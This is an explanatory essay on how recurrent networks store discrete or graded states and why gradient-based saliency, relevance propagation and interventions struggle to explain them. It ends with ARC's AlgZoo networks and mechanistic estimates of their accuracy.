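| Gates that depend on state and input | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gates that depend on input only | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Mamba with negative factors | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | not learned | not learned |
| Mamba-3 | 200 | 100 | not learned |
| Mamba | not learned | not learned | not learned |

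In the first two types, the update's response to an error depends on the current state. The other five have updates that are affine in the state, and Gated DeltaNet's update has the same form as those of the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5. Some affine networks lasted all 1,000 steps of the tests, and no one tested them for longer.

The researchers also added noise to the state at step 20 of the three-object task. In the first two types, the resulting error shrank while the symbolic states stayed distinct. In the Mamba variants, the error shrank only because everything in the state did, including the differences between symbols. In the network with input-only gates, the error grew.

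An affine network can still work for a while. Chung and colleagues divided the spread of vectors for the same symbol by the distance between the centres for different symbols. The symbols become hard to tell apart when this ratio passes one half. If the centres are 1 apart and each step adds an error of 0.002 in the same direction, the ratio reaches one half after about 250 steps. The step at which the ratio passed one half predicted how long the affine networks stayed accurate. Clear clusters in a snapshot are therefore weak evidence of a discrete mechanism. Disturbing the state is a much better test.

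Adding noise during training can make the states more discrete. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added noise inside the tanh of a 20-unit network, in proportion to each unit's previous value. Tanh passes noise through where it is steep but suppresses it where its output is near −1 or 1, because the curve is almost flat there. Training therefore pushed the active units to these extremes, while a penalty on the weights kept the rest near zero.

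On Tomita's third language, only four units were active, and the vectors formed eight tight clusters. The transitions between clusters were deterministic, and minimization gave the correct five-state automaton. When the researchers disturbed the state, it returned to the centre of a cluster within a few steps. The networks made no errors on strings of a million symbols, while an LSTM began to fail at around 300,000.

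The flat parts of tanh also block the gradient, but this success didn't require the networks to learn from a dependency a million symbols long. Backpropagation ran over only 25 steps, and random separators cut the training data into many short strings.

### What noise rules out

Noise also limits what a network can do in principle. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that under any reasonable kind of noise, however small, a network with a bounded state can recognize only languages that a finite automaton can recognize. Casey had claimed this for networks that never err, but Maass and Orponen found a mistake in Casey's proof. Casey's result about how a network must organize its state space seems unaffected, because it assumes that a finite automaton can recognize the language. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* extends the limit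 to a wider class of noisy machines.

This does not prove the automaton view because, as with finite precision, the automaton can be far too large to write out. If noise leaves each of a hundred units with 20 distinguishable levels, there are about $10^{130}$ combinations. A network could track a graded belief quite finely within that limit, although it could no longer separate infinitely many belief states.

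The kind of noise matters too. Maass and Orponen showed that if noise can never move a value by more than a small enough amount, then for every finite-automaton language there is a network that recognizes it without error. But Gaussian noise occasionally produces a jump of any size. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a network with Gaussian noise can judge long strings only by their last $r$ symbols, for some fixed $r$. Such a network can't reliably recognize even the strings that begin with 0. It can't reliably recognize parity either, since flipping the first bit of a long string changes its parity but not its last $r$ symbols.

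The proof uses the fact that at each step, the noise has at least a fixed probability $c$ of moving the network to a random state that doesn't depend on its previous one. After $r$ steps, the earlier state can change the probability of accepting the string by at most $(1-c)^r$. With $c = 0.01$, this limit is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps.

In practice $c$ can be far smaller. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves a value by more than 0.5 in a single step with probability about $10^{-23}$. The theorem is about strings of unlimited length, so a network that holds a firm bit for a million steps doesn't contradict it.

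### Counting without attractors

Some networks store whole numbers without pulling the state towards those numbers. An LSTM's memory cell can keep its old value in full and add or subtract 1, depending on the input. The gates only need to be fully open, which is easy to learn and maintain. A GRU mixes its old state with a candidate state in proportions that add up to 1, so its values stay between −1 and 1, and it would have to fit larger and larger counts into that range.

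Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, show that with limited precision, LSTMs and ReLU networks can therefore count without a built-in bound, while GRUs and tanh networks can't. ("Without a bound" ignores the largest number that the computer can store exactly.)

One experiment trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, to recognize strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM was correct up to 256 of each letter, and the activation of one of its units visibly rose and fell with the count. On longer strings, it accepted one b too many. The GRU began making this mistake at 39 of each letter, well within its training range, and had no clear counting unit. On random test strings with up to about 200 of each letter, the LSTM scored 100 percent and the GRU 87 percent.

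Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's drift to gates that are not quite fully open. If each step up differs in size from each step down by 0.002, the count is off by 0.5 after 250 steps up and 250 down. A counter that fully keeps its old value passes the gradient back undiminished, but it also keeps every error. So this network avoids the latching trade-off by giving up error correction. Its values are discrete in the sense that they lie close to whole numbers, but the dynamics don't hold them there.

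### Discrete outputs from a continuous loop

Torre and colleagues trained networks to imitate hidden Markov models, and judging by their outputs alone, the networks look discrete. The main networks had 150 units and received 100 random numbers at each step. Since there is no single correct sequence to generate, training compared whole batches of generated sequences with batches from the hidden Markov model. The simplest of these models has two hidden conditions and a 5 percent chance of switching between them at each step.

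In the slow regions of the loop described earlier, the favoured output stayed the same for more than eight steps on average, and small disturbances mostly faded. Each slow region led into a "kick zone", where some disturbances grew. From the kick zone, the state crossed to the other slow region in a step or two, almost regardless of further noise.

Two groups of three units, which the researchers call kick neurons, start the crossings. In a slow region, their total input is well below zero, so their ReLU output is zero. In the kick zone, it is close to zero, so a little noise can turn them on. Two larger populations, about 70 units in all, accumulate the random input and drive the kick neurons. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons or cut off the noise that drives them, the state stayed in its current region. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the next region. Changing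 the noise to unrelated units did not stop the switching.

A table with two states and a 5 percent chance of switching at each step describes the network's behaviour well, because the network matched the source in how often each output occurred, how often the output changed, and which output followed which. But the table seems to be wrong about the mechanism. In the source, the chance of switching is the same however long the present condition has lasted, so stays average 20 steps, with a standard deviation of about 19.5. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as nearly periodic, which suggests that its stays vary less. The table also omits the size of the loop, which grows with the variance of the random input.

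The mismatch is clearer for chains with up to five hidden conditions. The network reproduced the finer mixture of outputs by changing the angle at which the output layer reads the loop, not by adding slow regions. A five-state table can match these outputs, but the network does not have five corresponding states. A better discrete description would list a slow region, a kick zone and a crossing for each direction of travel. Torre and colleagues used simple, symmetrical sources with at most three outputs, so more varied sources may lead to other mechanisms.

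We would expect graded states in a network that has to remember a continuous quantity. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) describes networks that had to remember a location. Their states settled on a nearly flat surface where almost any value stayed where it was, and this happened across different random starts and network sizes.

### A possible reconciliation

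The merging results and the latching trade-off are consistent if networks learn firm states from short sequences and then use them on long ones. Enough of the gradient may survive through a firm latch for the network to learn over 10 steps, though not over 1,000. But once the states have merged, the same transitions apply at every step, so the network can remember something for 1,000 steps without needing a gradient over that many.

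The order of events in van Rossem and Saxe's experiment is also consistent with this explanation. The network fitted the data while its states were still separate, and the states merged afterwards, when the network had little left to learn from distant errors.

This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied dependency length while measuring both the gradient and the merging. Short training sequences may not be enough either. In *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks*, Brownell (2026) trained networks to move between stable states and found that short evaluation periods produced shortcuts, with networks that seemed accurate but had no lasting attractors. Brownell used a local learning rule instead of backpropagation through time, so the result is a warning rather than a direct counterexample.

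There is less evidence from natural data. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* reports that networks trained only to accept or reject strings did not form well-separated states on real word data. The researchers got better clusters by training the network to produce an output at every step and by penalizing recurrent weights that stretch the state. When used to inflect words, the extracted transducers matched hand-written ones in Cebuano (86.5 percent accuracy) and Tajik (93.8 percent). In Tagalog they reached 38 percent, compared with 78 percent for the hand-written one. So networks can form discrete states on natural data, at least when training encourages them to.

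Recurrent language models often fail on texts longer than those in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes this to states that the models never encountered in training. Starting each training sequence from the final state of another one fixed the problem in 100 steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training. Afterwards, the distribution of states hardly changed as the text got longer. Such a distribution could consist of separate clusters or a continuous cloud, so this result doesn't show whether the states are discrete or graded.

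An experiment on computer code could test whether training produces discrete states or graded ones. A program can label each character as inside or outside quotation marks, and LSTMs are known to track this distinction. Researchers could train one network on ordinary code and another on code without short quotations. During training, they would measure the gradient from the closing mark back to the opening one, and how tightly the "inside" states cluster relative to their distance from the "outside" states. They would then move the state part of the way from "inside" to "outside" and let the network continue.

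If short examples allow firm states to form, the first network should return to "inside" after a small push and switch after a large one, and its clusters should tighten while the gradient over short quotations is still usable. The second network should stay graded or fail to learn the task. If ordinary training produces graded states even with short examples, the effect of a small push should persist in the first network too, and the probability it assigns to a closing mark should change in proportion to the size of the push.

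## What credit from the future means for explaining a state

A network that tracks quotation marks has to store information at the opening mark that it uses mostly at the closing one. Training can produce this because the gradient for a state depends on the losses at the present step and all later ones. The state may therefore contain numbers that don't affect the present output. A researcher who compares the state only with the present input and output can miss those numbers or mislabel them.

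In a copying task, a network reads a sequence such as b, a, b and then repeats it. Suppose training applies a loss only while the network repeats the sequence. The immediate part of the gradient is then zero during reading, so whatever training adds to the state in that phase comes from losses at later steps. The outputs during reading don't help a researcher explain the state, because training never applied a loss to them.

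The inputs only partly explain what a state means. In the layered code that small GRUs learned for the repeat task, reading a "b" changes the state by an amount that determines when the network will output the b. "Has read a b" would be a reasonable label for this change, but it leaves out the timing, which becomes visible only once the network starts repeating.

Ordinary next-word prediction has a loss at every step, so the features that help with later predictions may be the same ones that help with the current one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much of a state exists because it helps later steps.

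### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named the two possibilities. In pre-caching, a model prepares for later steps by computing something irrelevant to the present one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most at the present step are also the ones later steps need. Wu et al. studied transformers, in which later positions read the states of earlier ones directly.

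Their test, called myopic training, cuts the gradient from each loss to the states at earlier positions. The model can still read those states, but training no longer adjusts them for later use. If the model does much worse, pre-caching was important.

In one artificial task, the model receives a random number $x$ and a switch at every step. It has to output $x$ if the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on, which happens with probability $p$. Computing $\sin(10x)$ as soon as $x$ arrives is useless at that step but makes the later sum easy.

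Normally trained models computed $\sin(10x)$ early. A linear probe found it in the state after the first layer, and the probe couldn't have computed it from $x$, because the two are almost uncorrelated. With $p = 0.3$, the loss was 0.003 for the normal model and 1.03 for the myopic one, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. With $p = 0.01$, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10. About 90 percent of the stored values are never needed at that setting, so a feature can be worth storing even if it usually goes unused.

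On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model that couldn't read earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. But when they applied the same test to pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size.

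Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 and 3.29. Part of the difference may be that their version of myopic training also stops later losses from adjusting the weights that turn earlier states into a form attention can use, while Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust them. Even so, probes for parts of speech and other syntax did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

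Rofin and colleagues identify another source of apparently useless features, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others where it has no use. The same should hold for recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at every step.

They separated these effects in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal. Probes still recovered the contents of those squares better than chance, though less well than for the squares that mattered. They then repeated the training run and calculated how far each part of the gradient had pushed the model towards its final features. For the irrelevant squares, the immediate loss made no clear contribution, while later losses and shared weights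 both did.

A feature can also serve later steps without being a forecast. In Gemma 2, a pretrained language model, Rofin and colleagues measured how much removing a feature changed later predictions compared with the immediate one. The features with the largest later effects were on average less useful for predicting specific upcoming tokens with a linear map. A probe trained to read upcoming words from the state could easily miss a value such as $\sin(10x)$, which is used to compute a later answer. How far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found short horizons in models trained on an artificial grammar and longer ones in models trained to find paths.

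Some evidence suggests that predicting the next token and storing information for later tokens compete for capacity in a model's state. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer an extra slot after each token for making its prediction. Later tokens can read only recent prediction slots, so the token's own slot has to carry whatever they will need in the long run. With 1.68 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the same extra computation but no separation reached 2.410, so the separation seems to account for about 0.02 of the 0.068 improvement.

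A plain tanh network uses the same vector to produce its present output and to store content for later. An LSTM can separate these two functions to some extent, because its output gate can keep stored content from affecting the present output. When that gate is closed, a researcher who looks only at the output will see no trace of the content.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to work out moves in advance.

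In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained on levels with four boxes and an 8 by 8 grid. Each of its three LSTM layers keeps 32 memory-cell values for every square. The network updates its state three times per move.

The researchers trained linear probes for two variables on each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both depend on moves the agent has not yet made. Probes that read the 32 values at a square did far better than probes that read the board itself. When they mapped the results over the whole board, the researchers saw connected routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

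To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the state along the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, across the three layers.

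| Route changed | Directions from trained probes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar network, using difficult levels and changing only the square where the box or agent was. Their probe for box directions predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Editing the state along this probe's directions changed the box's move as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

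The probe for the agent's own direction predicted fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 72.3 out of 100, compared with 86.4 for boxes. But editing the state along the probe's directions changed the agent's move as intended in only 7.1 percent of cases. Bush and colleagues had almost always redirected the agent, but they used simple levels and repeated the change at many steps. One possible explanation is that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes and works out the agent's path from that plan.

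Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the mechanism. Some channels of the hidden state each stand for a direction. A high value at a square means a box will move in that direction when it reaches the square, while obstacles get negative values. The weights between these channels match the change in position that each move causes, so they extend a route forward from a box or backward from a target.

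A researcher who compared such a channel with the current board would often find a high value at an empty square and might dismiss it as noise. The meaning of that value becomes clear only many moves later, when a box reaches the square.

These agents learned from rewards, though, and the learning signal for each move already reflects later rewards. Credit from the future can therefore reach a move without flowing back through the state. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a feedforward agent, which has to recompute its plan at every move.

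### Why saliency maps miss old inputs

Researchers often explain a network's decision by calculating how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. They call the result a saliency map. For an input at step $t$ and an output score $S$ at the last step $T$, the saliency is the size of

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\; J_T \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

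The product in the middle is the one that carries error back during training. Where it vanishes, the saliency vanishes too.

Suppose the single-neuron latch from earlier, with a weight of 1.25, receives a first input of +1 and then 20 inputs of 0.01 each, which are too small to flip the stored bit. The final state is 0.914. If the first input had been −1, the final state would have been −0.861. The table compares three ways of measuring how much an input matters.

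| Measure | First input (+1) | Last input (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the final state | 0.00002 | 1 |
| Share under relevance propagation (explained below) | 80% | 1% |
| Change in the final state if the input's sign flips | 1.77 | 0.02 |

The first input decided the answer, but its gradient is about 40,000 times smaller than that of the last input, which did not affect the sign. The gradient is correct, since changing the first input from 1 to 1.01 would make almost no difference, but that is because the network stores the bit so firmly. Saliency maps therefore assign the least credit to the most firmly stored memories.

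This can happen even when training went well, if the network learned its latch from short sequences and researchers then explain its decisions on long ones.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this with artificial data. Each example had 100 features over 100 time steps, all random noise except for a block of values that the researchers shifted up for one class and down for the other. With the block between steps 30 and 70, an LSTM classified 98.6 percent of examples correctly, yet the overlap between its saliency map and the data was 0.000. The overlap measure also counts the noise outside the block, so even the best map scored only 0.124. With the block in the first 30 steps, the LSTM barely learned the task, classifying only 53.4 percent of examples correctly, so a blank map in that case doesn't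 show that the saliency method failed.

Another experiment used brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the scans from that period contain no usable information about the task. But more than 70 percent of the features that the LSTM's saliency maps ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing the top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent.

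Ismail and colleagues then built a variant of the LSTM that can read all earlier inputs directly at every step, which gives the gradient a short path back. When they removed the features that this variant's saliency maps ranked highest, the accuracy of the original LSTM fell by 6 percent. The original had relied on inputs that its own maps didn't highlight. But the variant is a different network, so its maps don't directly explain the original.

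The problem may be less general than their derivation implies. In the derivation, the Jacobian is shrunk at every step by both the output gate and the forget gate, which controls how much of the old memory cell is kept. But the cell passes directly from one step to the next, and along that path only the forget gate multiplies the gradient. With that gate at 0.99, 61 percent of the gradient is left after 50 steps. An LSTM that keeps its cell almost unchanged could therefore have quite informative saliency maps.

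Explanation methods also face difficulties besides vanishing gradients. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, compared many explanation methods on 70 artificial datasets, using only networks with over 95 percent accuracy. They replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest and measured how fast accuracy fell. For LSTMs, no method was clearly better than a random ranking, including methods that change inputs and rerun the network instead of using gradients.

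The methods also had trouble with networks that aren't recurrent. They usually found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature at those steps as important. Ismail and colleagues got better results by scoring time steps and features separately. They masked one whole time step at a time and measured how much the saliency map changed, then masked single features within the steps that mattered. For one convolutional network, this raised a combined score for precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. This approach is much slower, because a series with 50 steps and 50 features can need about 2,500 extra saliency maps.

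### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids the product of slopes. It starts with the network's output score and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the units that produced it. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), each unit hands on exactly the amount of relevance that it received, and the method works on any recurrent network once it is unrolled. The basic rule is

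$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable. A function such as tanh passes relevance back unchanged, as *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) explains, so its flat parts do no harm.

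In the latch example, about 99 percent of each new state comes from the previous state and about 1 percent from the new input. After 20 steps, the first input still has 80 percent of the relevance. That share is much closer to the truth than the gradient is, but it becomes less accurate over time. After 200 small inputs, it would fall to about 11 percent, even though the first input still determines the answer.

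Gates need a further rule because they multiply another signal instead of adding to it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed one for LSTMs and GRUs in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. In the LSTM version that the 2018 evaluation uses, all the relevance goes to the signal and none to the gate. A symbol that erases the memory cell by closing a gate therefore gets no relevance for doing so, even though the answer might be different without that symbol.

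Arras and colleagues tested their rule on an LSTM that sorted text into five levels of sentiment, and the rule did better than an earlier gradient-based method. Their network read each text in both directions, which gives the first words a short path to the output, so the experiment is a weak test of how the rule handles long memory.

### Replacing parts of a run and following the effects

Small changes can be misleading, so researchers can make a large one by replacing an input or part of a state. In the latch example, flipping the first input immediately shows that it matters.

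*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that replacing a component's value with zero can push a model far outside its normal range, and that using a value from a different input avoids this but requires suitable pairs of inputs. In the latch, the state never stays at zero for long, and the small positive inputs would push it back towards the positive attractor. If the stored bit was positive, setting the state to zero would leave the answer positive, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the state didn't matter.

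Replacing one item at a time also fails when several items carry the same information. This may partly explain why such methods did badly in the 2020 benchmark. In some of its datasets, more than a third of the features were informative, so a network could easily do without any one of them.

Researchers can find out when a unit matters by silencing it for only part of a run, which is called windowed ablation. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 conference paper, combines this with local linearization. That method uses the Jacobians along the actual run to estimate how strongly each unit influences the others at each moment. On artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the combined method recovered the right circuits with high precision.

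An earlier version, *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, applied the method to a network that had to store bits and respond according to context. When the context changed, the same units held the memory, but a separate group that controlled access to it rearranged its connections. Averaging over the whole run would have hidden this difference.

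Silencing each of 150 units in each of ten windows takes 1,500 runs per input, and testing every pair of units in each window takes more than 110,000. Like saliency maps, the linear part is reliable within a short window but not across a latch.

A network can also rebuild what the researcher removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes models that apply the same layers to a text several times. In one of them, removing a single concept's direction during the second pass changed no answers, because the later passes restored it. Removing ten directions at once did have an effect. Finding no effect after a brief, narrow removal is therefore weak evidence that the removed content is unimportant.

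The most direct way to study a feature that serves later steps is to change it once and record the effect on every later output. In the copying task, changing the part of the state that stores the second symbol should have no effect until the network outputs that symbol. Rofin and colleagues did something similar with Gemma 2. They removed one feature at one position, measured how far each later prediction moved, and divided the total by the effect on the immediate prediction. Features with unusually high or low ratios tended to be about code and other formal text.

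This also takes a lot of computation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a non-recurrent model of gene activity, tracing 4,065 features from one layer to later layers took 17.7 hours on only 20 cells. It would have taken about 20 days if the researchers hadn't stored the unmodified runs. With a recurrent network, researchers can reuse the states before the change but must recompute all the later ones.

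The test can also miss a feature if the network never uses it in the chosen continuation. In the sine task with $p = 0.01$, a researcher who changed a stored value would see no effect in about nine out of ten continuations. The inputs after the change therefore have to include some that make the network use the feature.

### What training history leaves open

Truncated training limits how far back credit flows directly, but not how long information lasts, because a network can hold one bit of information for far longer than the training block in which it learned to do so. A researcher tracing a feature therefore needs to keep following it past the point where the backward pass stopped. In the myopic GPT-2, a more extreme example, later losses sent no credit to earlier states, yet the model still got most of the benefit of context from those states.

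A trained network's gradients don't show which losses produced a feature either. At the end of successful training, the total gradient is close to zero on average, whether the present and future parts are both small or cancel each other out. Rofin and colleagues had to repeat the whole training run to separate the sources for Othello. They note that their ratios for Gemma 2 describe the region around the finished model, not how training reached it.

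Even a complete training history wouldn't establish what a feature does now. A feature may have appeared because it helped at one step and then acquired a different use at another. Someone could set the weights of the parity network by hand, without any training, and its state would stand for "odd" or "even" just as well. Two networks with identical weights respond identically to every intervention, whatever their histories. A researcher who knows that later losses shaped a state has good reason to look for later effects, but can identify those effects only by intervening.

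## Are recurrent networks harder to explain than feedforward ones?

Three practical differences make recurrent networks harder to explain than feedforward ones, even though an unrolled recurrent network is a feedforward network with shared weights. One is depth, because an explanation of ten unrolled layers covers only inputs of length ten, and the work of checking cases can grow very fast with length. In a ReLU network with 16 units, each unit is either on or off at each step, which allows up to $2^{160}$ combinations over ten steps (about $10^{48}$), each with its own linear formula. Over twenty steps, the maximum is the square of that number.

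The same weight also acts at every step, whether the state holds one number or a summary of nine, so a description of what the weight does at step 2 may be wrong at step 9.

Approximation errors may also add up to more in a recurrent network, because it uses the same weights at every step. Suppose a description gets the state wrong by 0.01 at each step, and later steps pass the error on unchanged. After ten steps, the errors may all point the same way and add up to 0.1. In a feedforward network whose layers have different weights, ten such errors would probably be unrelated and typically add up to about 0.03.

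### Deducing accuracy from the weights

To find out how much these differences matter, we need a measure of how well someone understands a network. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed one and released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small test networks. They are recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights), trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC thinks researchers have spent too little time trying to fully understand slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones.

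ARC's test is whether a researcher can deduce the network's accuracy from its weights. Researchers usually measure accuracy by running the network on many random inputs and counting the right answers, but this doesn't explain why the network is that accurate. ARC calls an accuracy figure derived from the network's structure a mechanistic estimate.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) illustrates the difference with a network that takes $n$ bits as input. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give $100/2^n$, because the outputs on those hundred inputs are known and there is no structural reason to expect the same output on the others.

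Understanding a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is $10^{-18}$, and measuring that by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

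ARC grades an estimate in two ways. The easier standard is to match the squared error of random sampling with the same amount of computation. The harder one counts bits of "surprise", where a coincidence with probability 1 in $2^k$ adds $k$ bits.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin toss that came up "true", which adds 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit of explanation, but an OR of random inputs is true three quarters of the time, so the total falls to about 107 bits. Comparing the rest of the gates shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. These comparisons add another 22 bits and leave nothing to explain,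 because a statement or its negation is always true, so the total falls to 23 bits.

A network counts as fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights, which roughly measures how unlikely random weights would be to do as well. The surprise count is somewhat arbitrary, since assigning 1 bit to the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely.

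### A network with two neurons

The recurrent networks that ARC has studied for the longest time read a list of numbers, one at a time, and have to find the position of the second-largest. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0. At the end, the network outputs one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is its answer.

For lists of two numbers, ARC built a network by hand with two ReLU neurons, $u$ and $v$. The input weights are +1 and −1, and both neurons start at 0:

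$$u_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - u_{t-1} + v_{t-1})$$
$$v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_t + u_{t-1} - v_{t-1})$$

The score for the first position is $u_2 - v_2$, and the score for the second is $v_2 - u_2$.

| Input | State after first number | State after second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | −1, 1 | second position |
| 1, 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −1 | first position |

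Both answers are right, and a short argument shows, without running the network, that its accuracy is 100 percent. After the first step, $u$ holds $x_1$ if it is positive and $v$ holds its absolute value if it is negative, so $u_1 - v_1 = x_1$. At the next step $u$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $v$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, so the first score is $x_2 - x_1$. This score is positive exactly when the second number is larger, which makes the first number the second-largest.

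For the input 1, 2, the state is (1, 0) after each step, but its meaning changes. After the first step it means that the first number was 1, and after the second step it means that the second number was larger than the first by 1.

### Three trained networks

The trained network of the same shape has 10 parameters and makes a mistake on about one input in 13,000. ARC rescaled its neurons so that the input weights became +1 and −1, without changing the outputs. The network divides the plane of possible input pairs into six wedges. In each wedge, the difference between the two scores is $a x_1 - b x_2$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants specific to that wedge.

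In four of the wedges it is enough to know which of $a$ and $b$ is larger. The other two contain the line where the inputs are equal, so there the network is accurate only if $a$ and $b$ nearly match. They match only to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network's dividing line is slightly tilted. ARC calculated that the network gives the wrong answer for about one input in 13,000 ($2\pi \times 2{,}048$). Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for a comparable estimate.

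The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four easy wedges, and 11 for each of the two near-matches. ARC considers this a full understanding because the network plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimization.

Checking wedge by wedge would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The next network takes three numbers as input and has four neurons, 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5 percent. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's parts to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99 percent accuracy.

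ARC does not understand the third network, which has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and has 432 parameters. It is right 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With so many possible regions, ARC looked for neurons with a readable meaning instead. Two of them, called $p$ and $q$ here, depend almost only on each other and the input:

$$p_t \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1} + q_{t-1}), \qquad q_t \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - p_{t-1} - q_{t-1})$$

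On the inputs 3, 5, 4, 7 they behave as follows.

| Input | p | q | p + q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The sum $p + q$ is the largest number so far (or 0 if all the numbers were negative), which can be proved by induction. If $p + q$ equals the maximum $M$ before a step, then $p$ becomes $M$ and $q$ becomes the amount by which the new input exceeds $M$, so their sum is the new maximum.

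Three more neurons use this pair. One holds the gap between the running maximum and the latest input. The other two hold similar gaps, but each leaves one particular earlier input out of the maximum. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task. For the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 5 and 9. The 5 is the second-largest number, and its position shows where the largest number is. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reached 99 percent accuracy.

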